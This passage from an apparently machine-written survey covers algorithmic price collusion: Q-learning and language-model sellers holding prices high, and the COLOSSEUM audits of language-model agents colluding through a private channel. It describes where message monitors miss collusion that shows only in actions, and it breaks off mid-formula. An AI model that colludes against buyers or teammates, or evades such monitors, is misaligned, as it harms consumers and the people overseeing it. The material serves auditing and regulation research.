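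In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. All the firms know that a low price was due to weak demand, yet they start a price war anyway, because without price wars cheating would pay. With M for a firm's profit in normal periods, C for its competitive profit and F for the probability that the price falls below the trigger, the arrangement is worth:

V = C/(1 − γ) + (M − C) / [ 1 − γ + (γ − γᵀ)F ]

where a price war lasts T − 1 periods. Suppose γ = 0.95, price wars last five periods and F = 0.1. The second term is then 30 per cent lower than it would be if price wars never happened, so false alarms cost the cartel almost a third of its extra profit.

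Green and Porter note that the firms must all observe a common variable to keep track of whether they are in a price war. Suppose instead that two sellers each had a private signal that wrongly indicated cheating 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other's. Exactly one seller would start a price war in 18 per cent of periods, and both would in only 1 per cent. When only one did, the other would see its rival flooding the market and could easily take this for cheating. Punishment therefore works only if the sellers draw roughly the same conclusion at the same time, and a public price ensures this.

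*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tests Q-learning sellers on this problem. The market price is d − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two sellers' outputs and d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing. On average, each seller earns 10,000 when both produce the competitive amount of 100, and 11,250 when both produce 75, which maximises their joint profit.

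Suppose each of the two sellers is meant to produce 75. If both do and demand is low, the price is 290 − 150 = 140. If demand is high but one seller produces 95, the price is 310 − 170 = 140 again. A seller that has kept to 75 cannot tell which happened.

The two sellers learned to collude even though each based its output only on the last price. Calzolari and colleagues report substantial extra profits, which shrank as prices became less informative. Low prices set off price wars whether the cause was a forced deviation or weak demand, much as in Green and Porter's theory. The price wars were harsh at first and then faded over several periods. Since the sellers remembered only one period, the last price must have indicated how far a price war had gone. Green and Porter had assumed that firms would need an explicit agreement to set up anything this complex.

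### Demand that both sellers can see

Better information about demand can make collusion either easier or harder. If sellers can tell that weak demand caused a low price, they have less need to start price wars when no one has undercut. They can also set the best cartel price for each level of demand. But a seller who knows that demand is unusually high also knows that undercutting is unusually profitable now, while any punishment will fall partly in ordinary times, when there is less profit to lose.

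*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) uses an example market to show when each effect dominates. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to produce, and the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Total demand at price p is 6 − p in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, and the two are equally likely in each period. The monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. If the sellers split the market at those prices, each earns 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom.

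A seller who slightly undercuts the monopoly price in a boom gains about 12.5. If its rival responds by pricing at zero forever, the undercutter loses an average of 8.5 in each later period. This threat deters undercutting only if 8.5γ/(1 − γ) is at least 12.5, so the discount factor γ must be at least 0.595. Less patient sellers have to lower their boom price until undercutting is no longer profitable. Sellers who cannot see demand always charge 4 and earn 8 each on average. Undercutting then gains about 8 and loses an average of 8 in each later period, so γ = 0.5 is enough.

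The table gives the most that each seller can earn per period under this threat:

| Discount factor γ | Neither sees demand | Both see demand | Prices when both see demand (slump, boom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3, 1.0 |
| 0.55 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 3, 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 3, 5.0 |

In this example, perfect forecasts help sellers collude if γ is above about 0.59 and hinder them if it is between 0.5 and 0.59. Below 0.5, sellers cannot collude with or without forecasts. These thresholds depend on the market, but in general forecasts hinder collusion when the extra temptation to undercut in a predicted boom outweighs the future profit at stake. As Ye reports, Miklós-Thal and Tucker showed in 2019 that more accurate predictions increase sellers' incentive to undercut in periods of high demand. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, lists this effect among the arguments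 in favour of pricing algorithms.

Ye then let Q-learning sellers play this market, with prices from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. They saw the current level of demand and remembered last period's prices. These were the commonest patterns in 1,000 sessions at each of two discount factors:

| γ | Pattern | Share of sessions | Average price in slump | Average price in boom | Profit, relative to the best possible |
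|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Same price always | 49% | 2.66 | 2.66 | 81% |
| 0.96 | Higher in booms | 28% | 2.11 | 2.96 | 67% |
| 0.76 | Same price always | 24% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 28% |
| 0.76 | Lower in booms | 49% | 2.11 | 1.05 | 40% |

In theory, patient sellers should charge more in booms, but Ye's sellers mostly kept one price. Ye attributes this to the sellers remembering last period's prices but not that period's demand. A constant price is then the simplest rule to learn, because only one pair of past prices counts as normal. When Ye let the sellers remember past demand too, they charged more in booms in 57 per cent of sessions.

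The threat of punishment supported the constant price, though less firmly than in Calvano and colleagues' market. A forced price cut of 0.5 was profitable 17 per cent of the time in a slump and 31 per cent in a boom, but lost money on average in both.

The less patient sellers behaved more like the impatient sellers in the theory. According to Ye, they learned through exploration that undercutting in a boom was profitable, and they drove the boom price down until undercutting gained them little. Slump prices could stay higher because undercutting in a slump was less profitable. But the match with the theory is only qualitative. At γ = 0.76, a strong enough threat of punishment would support the monopoly price even in booms, so these sellers colluded far less than they could have.

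Their prices also failed the forced-deviation test, because about 55 per cent of the price cuts were profitable. Near-competitive prices were normal in booms, so sellers that remembered only one period couldn't tell a normal boom from a punishment. Ye suggests that the pattern persisted because prices returned to it so quickly after experiments that sellers had little experience of anything else. Punishment therefore explains the constant prices much better than it explains the low boom prices.

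Ye also tested what happens when only one seller sees demand. At γ = 0.76, sellers earned the least in this case, 1.92 each per period, compared with 3.38 when both saw demand and 3.63 when neither did. The seller that couldn't see demand treated its rival's lower prices during booms as cheating and retaliated, so prices ended up low all the time. At γ = 0.96, the differences in earnings were small, but sellers again earned slightly less when both saw demand than when neither did, although in theory forecasts should have helped them.

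### Which equilibrium survives

In a repeated market, charging competitive prices in every period is also an equilibrium, so the possibility of punishment alone cannot explain why learners end up colluding. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation based on how sellers explore.

Their sellers learn in long rounds called epochs. Each holds a belief about how its rivals respond to recent public signals, and plays close to its best reply to that belief throughout the epoch. Afterwards it may test the belief against the noisy signals it has collected. If the belief fails the test, the seller draws a new one at random. If it passes, the seller still draws a new one with probability:

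ξ^f(V)

where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit that the seller expects under its belief, and f is an increasing function. A seller that expects to do well therefore explores less.

Suppose ξ = 0.01 and f(V) = V. A seller with a value of 1 explores after 1 per cent of passed tests, and a seller with a value of 2 after 0.01 per cent. An equilibrium worth 2 to both sellers therefore lasts far longer than one worth 1 to both. An equilibrium worth 3 to one seller and 1 to the other is also short-lived, because the seller with a value of 1 keeps exploring. As ξ approaches zero, the sellers spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the lowest f(V) among them is as high as possible. If every seller has the same f, these are the equilibria that are best for the worst-off seller.

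Longer memory never lowers this minimum. Sellers who remember L + 1 public signals can ignore the oldest one and behave as they would with L, so every earlier equilibrium is still available, perhaps along with better ones. This result applies to the profits sellers expect. Their beliefs may be slightly wrong, so the minimum actual profit could fall a little.

Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose how much to produce. Memory must be long enough for the profit lost to punishment to exceed the gain from cheating. In Calzolari and colleagues' market, for example, a seller whose rival produces 75 can gain about 1,400 by producing more, but it loses 1,250 in each period of competitive output. Two periods of punishment are therefore enough if sellers are very patient and the signals are accurate.

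Under these conditions, Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable", meaning that even the worst-off firm earns more than the competitive benchmark in every outcome that survives. For identical firms, profits can come as close as one likes to the best that equal outputs allow. The claim rests on several assumptions:

- All firms use this learning rule with the same f, and keep their policies fixed during each epoch. They can also restart the game to collect more data on its opening periods.
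- Each firm knows its own profit function and how signals depend on outputs. The signals must be informative enough to distinguish any two policies that its rivals might follow.
- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than it earns in the competitive equilibrium.
- The firms have long memories, are very patient, and see public signals that report each firm's output with little noise.
- The range of possible beliefs is wide enough, and someone has chosen the learning parameters to suit the market. Tests must also make errors much less often than firms explore.
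- Exploration and test errors become vanishingly rare.

The assumption about signals excludes markets like Green and Porter's, where firms see only a price that depends on both total output and demand. The result also describes a limit and gives no estimate of how long firms would take to reach it, which could be very long because the number of histories grows rapidly with memory. With two firms and 15 possible outputs each, there are 225 pairs of outputs in one period and about 11 million sequences over three periods, even without noise. The theorem explains why one carefully designed kind of learner would favour collusion, but it doesn't cover the Q-learning sellers in the simulations, whose exploration fades with time regardless of how much they earn.

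## High prices without punishment

A seller that doesn't remember past prices cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. Two such sellers can still end up charging high prices if they learn from the same encounters and so make the same mistakes at the same time. Their prices can also be correlated if both get them from the same AI model.

### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two learners in a simple investment game. Each player has $2 and either invests it in a common pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both invest, each gets 2g, and if neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g.

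This is a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the money ("defecting") earns 2 − g more than investing ("cooperating") whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For two sellers, cooperating corresponds to charging a high price.

Each player uses Q-learning with no memory of past play, so it keeps only two estimates, one for each action. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it picks at random. After each round, it updates only the estimate for the action it took.

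In this example, g = 1.8, the learning rate α is 0.2, and the players count only the current reward (γ = 0). Each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator gets 1.8. Both players start with a slight preference for cooperating (C), but in round 1 Alice happens to try defecting (D).

| Round | Alice, Bob | Alice's estimates (C, D) | Bob's estimates (C, D) |
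|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.50, 3.40 | 3.50, 3.40 |
| 1 | D, C | 3.50, 3.48 | 3.16, 3.40 |
| 2 | C, D | 3.16, 3.48 | 3.16, 3.48 |
| 3 | D, D | 3.16, 3.18 | 3.16, 3.18 |
| 4 | D, D | 3.16, 2.95 | 3.16, 2.95 |
| 5 | C, C | 3.25, 2.95 | 3.25, 2.95 |
| 6 | C, C | 3.32, 2.95 | 3.32, 2.95 |

After round 2 the players have identical estimates, although only Alice experimented. Mutual defection then quickly lowers their estimates for D. Their estimates for C stay at 3.16 because neither player is trying it, even though a player who cooperated alone then would get only 1.8. Once their estimates for D fall below 3.16, both players switch back to C at the same time and earn 3.6, which seems to confirm that cooperating is better. If only one had switched back, its estimate for C would have dropped to 2.89 and it would have gone straight back to defecting.

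Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players' estimates rise and fall together because they learn from the same encounters. The cycle looks like a cartel's price war, with a deviation, a short spell of mutual defection and a return to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an observer cannot tell the two apart from outcomes alone. But neither player here remembers what the other did, so neither can be carrying out a threat.

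### Unequal learning rates

The players fall into this cycle because they learn about their two actions at very different speeds. With ε = 0.1, a player takes its preferred action in 95 per cent of rounds and the other in 5 per cent, so it updates the preferred action's estimate 19 times as often, and the other estimate goes out of date.

Banchio and Mantegazza work out how much exploration would prevent this. They approximate learning as a continuous process and assume that both players start with the same estimates. The threshold is:

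ε* = 1 − √( (2 − g)/g )

Players who explore at this rate or more always end up defecting. Below that rate, some starting estimates lead to defection and others to cycles in which the players cooperate at least half the time. With g = 1.8 the threshold is about 67 per cent, whereas studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 10 per cent or less. At 10 per cent, cooperation can persist once g exceeds about 1.1. When the players start with different estimates, their behaviour becomes chaotic, but the averages in simulations are similar.

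Equal learning rates prevent coupling with less exploration. Suppose each player updates both estimates after every round. For the action it didn't take, it uses the reward that action would have earned against the other player's actual move. In the example, defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating, so each update moves the estimated advantage of defecting a fifth of the way towards 0.2. It goes from −0.10 to −0.04 to +0.01, and from then on the player defects. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner with equal rates learns the dominant action in any game that has one, provided the other players keep trying all their actions occasionally. The other players may use different algorithms.

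The same reasoning applies to prices. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and the cheaper seller gets all of it. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves its rival with nothing, so charging 0.5 is the dominant strategy. Sellers that update only their estimate for the price they charged can still settle on 2, while sellers that update their estimates for both prices always end up at 0.5. Updating both requires knowing what the other price would have earned, which takes a good model of demand.

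The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study also updated one estimate at a time, so coupling may have contributed to their high prices. Coupling cannot have been the whole explanation, because those sellers remembered past prices and responded to forced price cuts.

### Keeping the same partner

If coupling raises prices, sellers that keep meeting one rival should charge more than sellers that keep changing rivals. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) compared the two arrangements in Calvano and colleagues' market. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before the first of 40 confirmatory runs, but they chose coupling as a possible explanation only after seeing most of the results.

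Each run had four agents, which traded in 16 two-seller markets at once for 8,000 rounds. A Q-learning table set each agent's price. A small language model attached to the table could write messages, but had too little weight to change the price the table preferred. The researchers varied three things:

- With fixed partners, agent A always faced B, and C always faced D. With shuffled partners, the researchers re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds.
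- Agents either could see their rival's last price or could not.
- Agents either could send each other short messages or could not.

This gives eight combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times. The table shows the average profit index over the course of training.

| Rival's prices | Messages | Fixed partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Visible | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
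| Hidden | No | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Hidden | Yes | 0.52 | 0.21 |

In the main registered result, fixed partners raised the index by 0.27 relative to shuffled partners (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Part of the difference arose because shuffling lowered profits. Random pricing scores 0.38 in this market, and the agents started at 0.39. When prices were hidden, the index rose from that level for agents with fixed partners and fell for agents with shuffled partners.

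The other registered tests were less informative. One tested whether fixed partners punish price cuts more. It was inconclusive, and the researchers had expected only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about. Another paired trained agents with a new partner, which lowered the index by 0.18. The drop could mean that the original partners had adapted to each other, or just that agents do worse with any new partner. In a third, hiding the rival's past prices from trained agents had no detectable effect on punishment.

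Arslan and colleagues decided to analyse visible and hidden prices separately only after the experiment, so these results are exploratory. Keeping partners fixed raised the resting price, the price a pair settles on when it stops experimenting, by 17 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The rise was the same size when prices were hidden, from 1.58 with shuffled partners to 1.66 with fixed ones. With hidden prices, agents could not see a price cut and so could not punish it. Messages didn't reveal price cuts either, because in a check the agents wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market.

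The effect also lasted longer when prices were hidden. At the end of training, fixed partners still had an advantage of 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) with hidden prices. With visible prices, the advantage was 0.15 and could have been zero (−0.13 to 0.46). Much of the effect with visible prices may therefore have come from fixed partners reaching high prices sooner.

Most of the resting prices in the hidden markets were not equilibria. From 80 per cent of the starting positions with fixed partners, an agent could have profited immediately by cutting its price, and its rival would never have responded. The agents had not learned this, which left buyers worse off than at competitive prices. In the first four sets of runs, buyers' surplus with hidden prices was 0.54 when partners were fixed and 0.63 when they were shuffled, compared with 0.72 at competitive prices and 0.33 at monopoly prices.

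### Telling punishment from an ordinary response

Where prices were visible, Arslan and colleagues used a forced-deviation test but corrected how they interpreted its results. They made one agent cut its price to four steps below its rival's. They then added up, over 25 rounds, how much lower the rival's price was than it would have been without the cut.

A rival with no interest in punishment would also lower its price. In this market, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.92 is 1.66, but the most profitable reply to 1.47 is 1.47. The researchers therefore calculated how a seller that always charged the best price for the current round would have responded to the same sequence of prices, and subtracted that:

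net response = actual response − best-reply response

With fixed partners and no messages, the rival's actual response to a price cut was 6.99, measured in price steps times rounds. The best-reply response was 3.38, so the remaining 3.61 might be punishment. In 43 per cent of the tests, the rival could not detect the cut because the agents' tables sorted prices into only four ranges. In the tests where it could, ordinary best replies accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four combinations with visible prices, and for more than all of it in the fourth.

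The correction can also remove some real punishment, because a rival that punishes keeps the other seller's price low, which makes the calculated best-reply response larger. It leaves the clearest evidence from Calvano and colleagues largely intact. In their test with a price cut of only 0.04, the best reply fell by about 0.02, but the rival's price fell by about 0.23.

### Was it coupling?

Arslan and colleagues ran exploratory tests of coupling, mostly with plain Q-learning agents, and recorded their predictions beforehand. The advantage of fixed partners appeared again in all 25 new sets of runs and averaged 0.31. It vanished with only two agents, where shuffling could not change anyone's partner. It also vanished, and became slightly negative, when agents updated their estimates for every price after each round, as Banchio and Mantegazza's theory implies. The researchers had also predicted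 that these agents' prices would fall close to the competitive level, but they did not.

Having only one partner seems to matter more than keeping the same partners. Compared with full shuffling, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17).

The experiment is consistent with coupling but does not establish it. The most direct evidence for coupling would be partners' value tables becoming alike. With hidden prices they did, but only slightly in the 25 new sets, where the average correlation was 0.036 for partners and 0.017 for agents that had never met. About half of the partners' similarity therefore did not come from meeting. Most of the results could also be explained by an agent with several partners learning the best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than a single partner's.

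### Sellers that ignore their rivals

The agents with hidden prices had to ignore their rivals' prices. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers who could take rivals' prices into account, though some don't. "Oblivious" sellers estimate demand from only their own past prices and sales, while "informed" sellers also use their rivals' prices.

In one of their simulated markets with two sellers, a seller's average sales are:

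2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Suppose both sellers are oblivious to each other and their prices happen to rise and fall together. When one seller raises its price by 1, it loses 1 in sales but gains back 0.4 because its rival's price has also risen. It concludes that each increase of 1 reduces its sales by only 0.6, so its best price is 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08. Both sellers then charge the cartel price. If their prices vary independently, each seller sees that an increase of 1 reduces its sales by the full 1, and they end up at 1.56.

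Wu and Zeevi's sellers vary their prices independently by adding random changes. If the changes shrink too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a wide range. Three simulations with the same settings ended at different prices, one near the competitive price, one near the cartel price and one in between. If the sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices become competitive, though the experiments cost them revenue.

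Informed sellers learn the true demand, and prices become competitive if even one is in the market. Informed sellers also earn more than oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to collusion, because each seller would earn more by paying attention to them. This assumes that sellers have access to rivals' prices, but in half of Arslan and colleagues' markets they did not.

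### One model for both sellers

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) model two sellers that both charge the price the same AI model recommends. The payoffs are the same as in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, except that r replaces g. Charging a high price counts as cooperation and charging a low price as defection. In each round the AI model is in a hidden mode, which is "high" with probability θ and "low" otherwise. Each seller independently has probability ρ of being recommended the price that matches the mode. The mode is therefore a shared signal that the sellers receive with noise, like the two cars whose cameras sometimes misread the longer queue.

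The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. This raises θ if high prices have earned more on average than low ones and lowers it if they have earned less.

Suppose r = 1.5. Each seller then gets 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets 3.5 and the other 1.5. With θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, the recommendations match 74.5 per cent of the time, so the average profits are:

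high price: 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62

low price: 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 = 2.38

Retraining therefore favours high prices, even though either seller would have earned more in any round by charging the low price. The comparison is misleading because a high recommendation usually means that the rival has received one too. When ρ = 0.7, the recommendations match only 58 per cent of the time. The averages are then 2.37 for the high price and 2.63 for the low price, so retraining favours low prices.

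High prices can last only if ρ exceeds:

ρ* = ½ [ 1 + √( (2 − r)/r ) ]

which is about 0.79 for r = 1.5. This is the threshold for spontaneous coupling in another form. A learner that explores at rate ε takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε/2, and setting ε to ε* in that expression gives ρ*. In both cases, two players follow a common tendency with independent errors, and high prices survive if the errors are rare enough.

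Above the threshold, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.15 eventually stays in the low mode all the time. If it starts higher, θ settles at about 0.85, and each seller charges the high price 74 per cent of the time. If ρ is exactly 1, the model eventually recommends the high price every time, unless it starts entirely in one mode.

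Retraining on more data at a time makes the outcome more predictable. Starting from θ = 0.5, 15 per cent of simulations reached the high-price outcome when the provider retrained after every round, and all did when it waited 64 rounds. Cao and Hu point out that companies often raise ρ by making a model's answers less random so that they are reliable, and that providers rarely retrain large models.

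Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to real language models. It assumes that both sellers' recommendations depend on a single draw of the mode, but separate requests to a language model do not normally share a random draw. The correlation would have to come from something that changes for both sellers at once, such as market news in both prompts. It also assumes that the provider retrains the language model according to how profitable its prices were. Cao and Hu note that major providers collect user data by default, which makes such retraining possible but does not show that it happens.

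### Markets of language models

Language models can reach high prices without retraining. Cao and Hu report that Fish and colleagues found GPT-4 sellers did so within 100 periods, while Q-learners need hundreds of thousands.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this depends on all sellers using the same model. Four sellers competed in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest from its provider, with reasoning set to the minimum. They saw the last 20 periods of prices and their own sales and profits, but could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods.

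| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
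| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low index in this table can result from overpricing as well as from competition. With four GPT sellers, prices usually drifted above the monopoly price. The sellers lost customers and so earned little, while buyers did even worse than under a cartel.

Sellers that run on the same model start at the same price. In every run, each Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and each Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped falling. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers all settled at 3.00, their opening price. Each earned less than half the competitive profit there, yet the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

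Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with Gemini tended to settle high, probably because Gemini started high. The market with one of each model had a much lower index than the average single-model market, and this is the best-supported result on mixing. None of the results for particular pairs remained significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

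The sellers that kept prices high gained less than their lower-priced rivals. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned more. After period 30, Gemini cut its price in only 22 per cent of the periods that followed a new undercut, and Claude in 18 per cent. Inertia seems to explain these settled prices better than punishment does.

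That doesn't make language-model sellers a clear example of high prices without threats. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes evidence from Fish and colleagues that their sellers avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in more than half of its notes. A seller may avoid cutting its price because it expects retaliation, even if its rival would not have retaliated.

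In an exploratory extension, Arslan and colleagues also ran their comparison on untrained language models. Without the rival's price in the prompt, fixed partners raised the index by 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.55 for the 14B version, and new runs reproduced the 7B result. But the sellers could have worked out the rival's price from their own sales, so punishment was possible here. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B priced high with or without fixed partners.

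### How fragile the high prices are

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied other differences between sellers. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the prompt told each agent how far ahead to plan. These are the resulting prices, as a percentage above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
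| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One large model (32B), one smaller (14B) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
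| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, much as Gemini led in Lee's markets. Both sets of experiments suggest that variety among sellers protects buyers only when it stops the sellers from settling on a high price.

The effects of patience and data are what we would expect if threats sustained the prices, since short-sighted sellers have little to fear from punishment and poorly informed ones struggle to detect cheating. But Keppo and colleagues say they cannot identify from their experiments how the agents arrived at their prices. An agent told to think only about the present might also price low simply because the prompt suggests it.

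Landlords who set rents with RealPage's software are a real example of competitors relying on a common source for prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US government's case against the company targeted information sharing as the means of coordination. Cao and Hu cite a March 2024 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned that pricing algorithms can facilitate illegal collusion even without an explicit agreement.

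## Detecting and preventing unwanted coordination

An auditor can start from the agents' behavior when there is no explicit agreement to cite. If the agents are supposed to share a goal, the most direct measure is how far their joint choice falls short of the best one for that goal.

### Measuring what the team loses

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use this measure to audit teams of language-model agents. They model each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Every agent controls some of the choices, and the team's score F is a sum of smaller scores, each of which depends on only a few of those choices:

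F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

where x lists all the agents' choices. The agents can talk beforehand but choose only once, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which of many earlier steps caused a loss.

In one environment, the agents divide up software tickets. Each knows only its own skills and free time. The score goes up for each finished ticket, especially an urgent one. It goes down with the effort the tickets take and whenever two agents claim the same ticket.

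A group of two or more agents is "Δ-collusive" if its choices cost the team at least Δ:

F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

Here x̃ combines the group's choices with baseline choices for everyone else, and x* is the best joint choice. Even honest agents rarely find the best joint choice, so in practice x* stands for what the agents choose when nobody is colluding.

Suppose three agents each take one of three tickets, with these made-up values to the team:

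| Agent | Fix a bug | Review code | Write documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The team also loses 10 points for each duplicate claim. In the best plan, A fixes the bug, B writes the documentation and C reviews the code, for a total of 23 points. If A and B privately agree that A will review the code and B will write the documentation, C has to fix the bug and the total drops to 17.

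This agreement would not be collusion under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires every colluder to gain, because B earns 7 either way. The loss test, however, cannot distinguish collusion from error, since the team would have lost the same 6 points if A had taken the review because it misjudged C's skills.

A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the loss. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it actually earned. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If the penalty for duplicates counts only against the team, C's regret is 8 − 1 = 7, A and B have none, and the advantage is 7. Under the best plan, the advantage would have been −0.5.

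This second measure is necessary because a coalition can gain without lowering the total. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some agents to favour their own coalition. When the coalition included the agent that hands out supplies, it usually did better than the other agents, yet the hospital's overall loss was no larger than without a coalition.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

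The main experiment tested whether agents collude without any instruction to do so. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and described it neutrally. Another language model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. In a comparison condition, the two agents also had instructions to maximise their joint reward. These are the changes relative to teams without a private channel:

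| Change | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. This seems too strong. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise in coalition advantage about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 1.19. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a significant rise over 50 seeds, but the researchers chose it for the longer test because its first result was high.

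The evidence about messages is firmer, with an average rise of 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71), but some of that rise may reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private-channel example, an agent suggests avoiding duplicates so that the team can cover more ground. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel.

Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 Instruct agents told to collude gained no clear advantage even when they could choose first, apparently because they passed up better tickets. Conversely, the message ratings missed collusion that appeared in the actions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, as Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues report in *Cooperative AI seminar*, a talk on the project. Across the 19 models, changes in the ratings did not reliably correspond to changes in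 coalition advantage.

Reading messages can still help stop collusion. In 40 pairs of runs with agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public one. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The monitor flagged every private agreement about who would take which ticket, harmful or not, so in ordinary use it could also discourage helpful planning.

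An August 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator, describes agents in an OpenAI evaluation that likewise coordinated through an explicit message board.

These results don't carry over directly to inferred signals. Agents that infer a signal leave no messages to read, and a willingness to use a private channel is weak evidence of whether agents would learn to exploit something they all observe. The loss measure works without messages, but it needs a known goal. Coalition advantage also needs a known coalition, and in these experiments the researchers chose its members.

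### What each audit can miss

The table applies four kinds of audit to cases from earlier sections and to collusion on paper.

| Case | Reading messages | Looking for punishment | Looking for profitable deviations | Replacing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents discuss colluding but act normally | Flags it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Sellers punish price cuts | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the auditor knows their costs | Finds it |
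| Sellers without memory have coupled estimates | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the auditor knows their costs | Misses it |
| Teammates follow a secret inferred signal against an opponent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the auditor can change the signal |

The usual way to look for punishment is a forced-deviation test, which makes one seller cut its price and checks whether the others retaliate. Coupled sellers pass this test because they don't remember the price cut. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that regulation will have to adapt to this "truly tacit collusion".

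Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose looking for profitable deviations instead. For each price a seller has charged, the auditor asks whether the seller would have earned more by charging some other price on all those occasions. With T rounds, and uₜ(p) for the seller's profit at price p given what its rivals charged in round t, the calibrated regret is:

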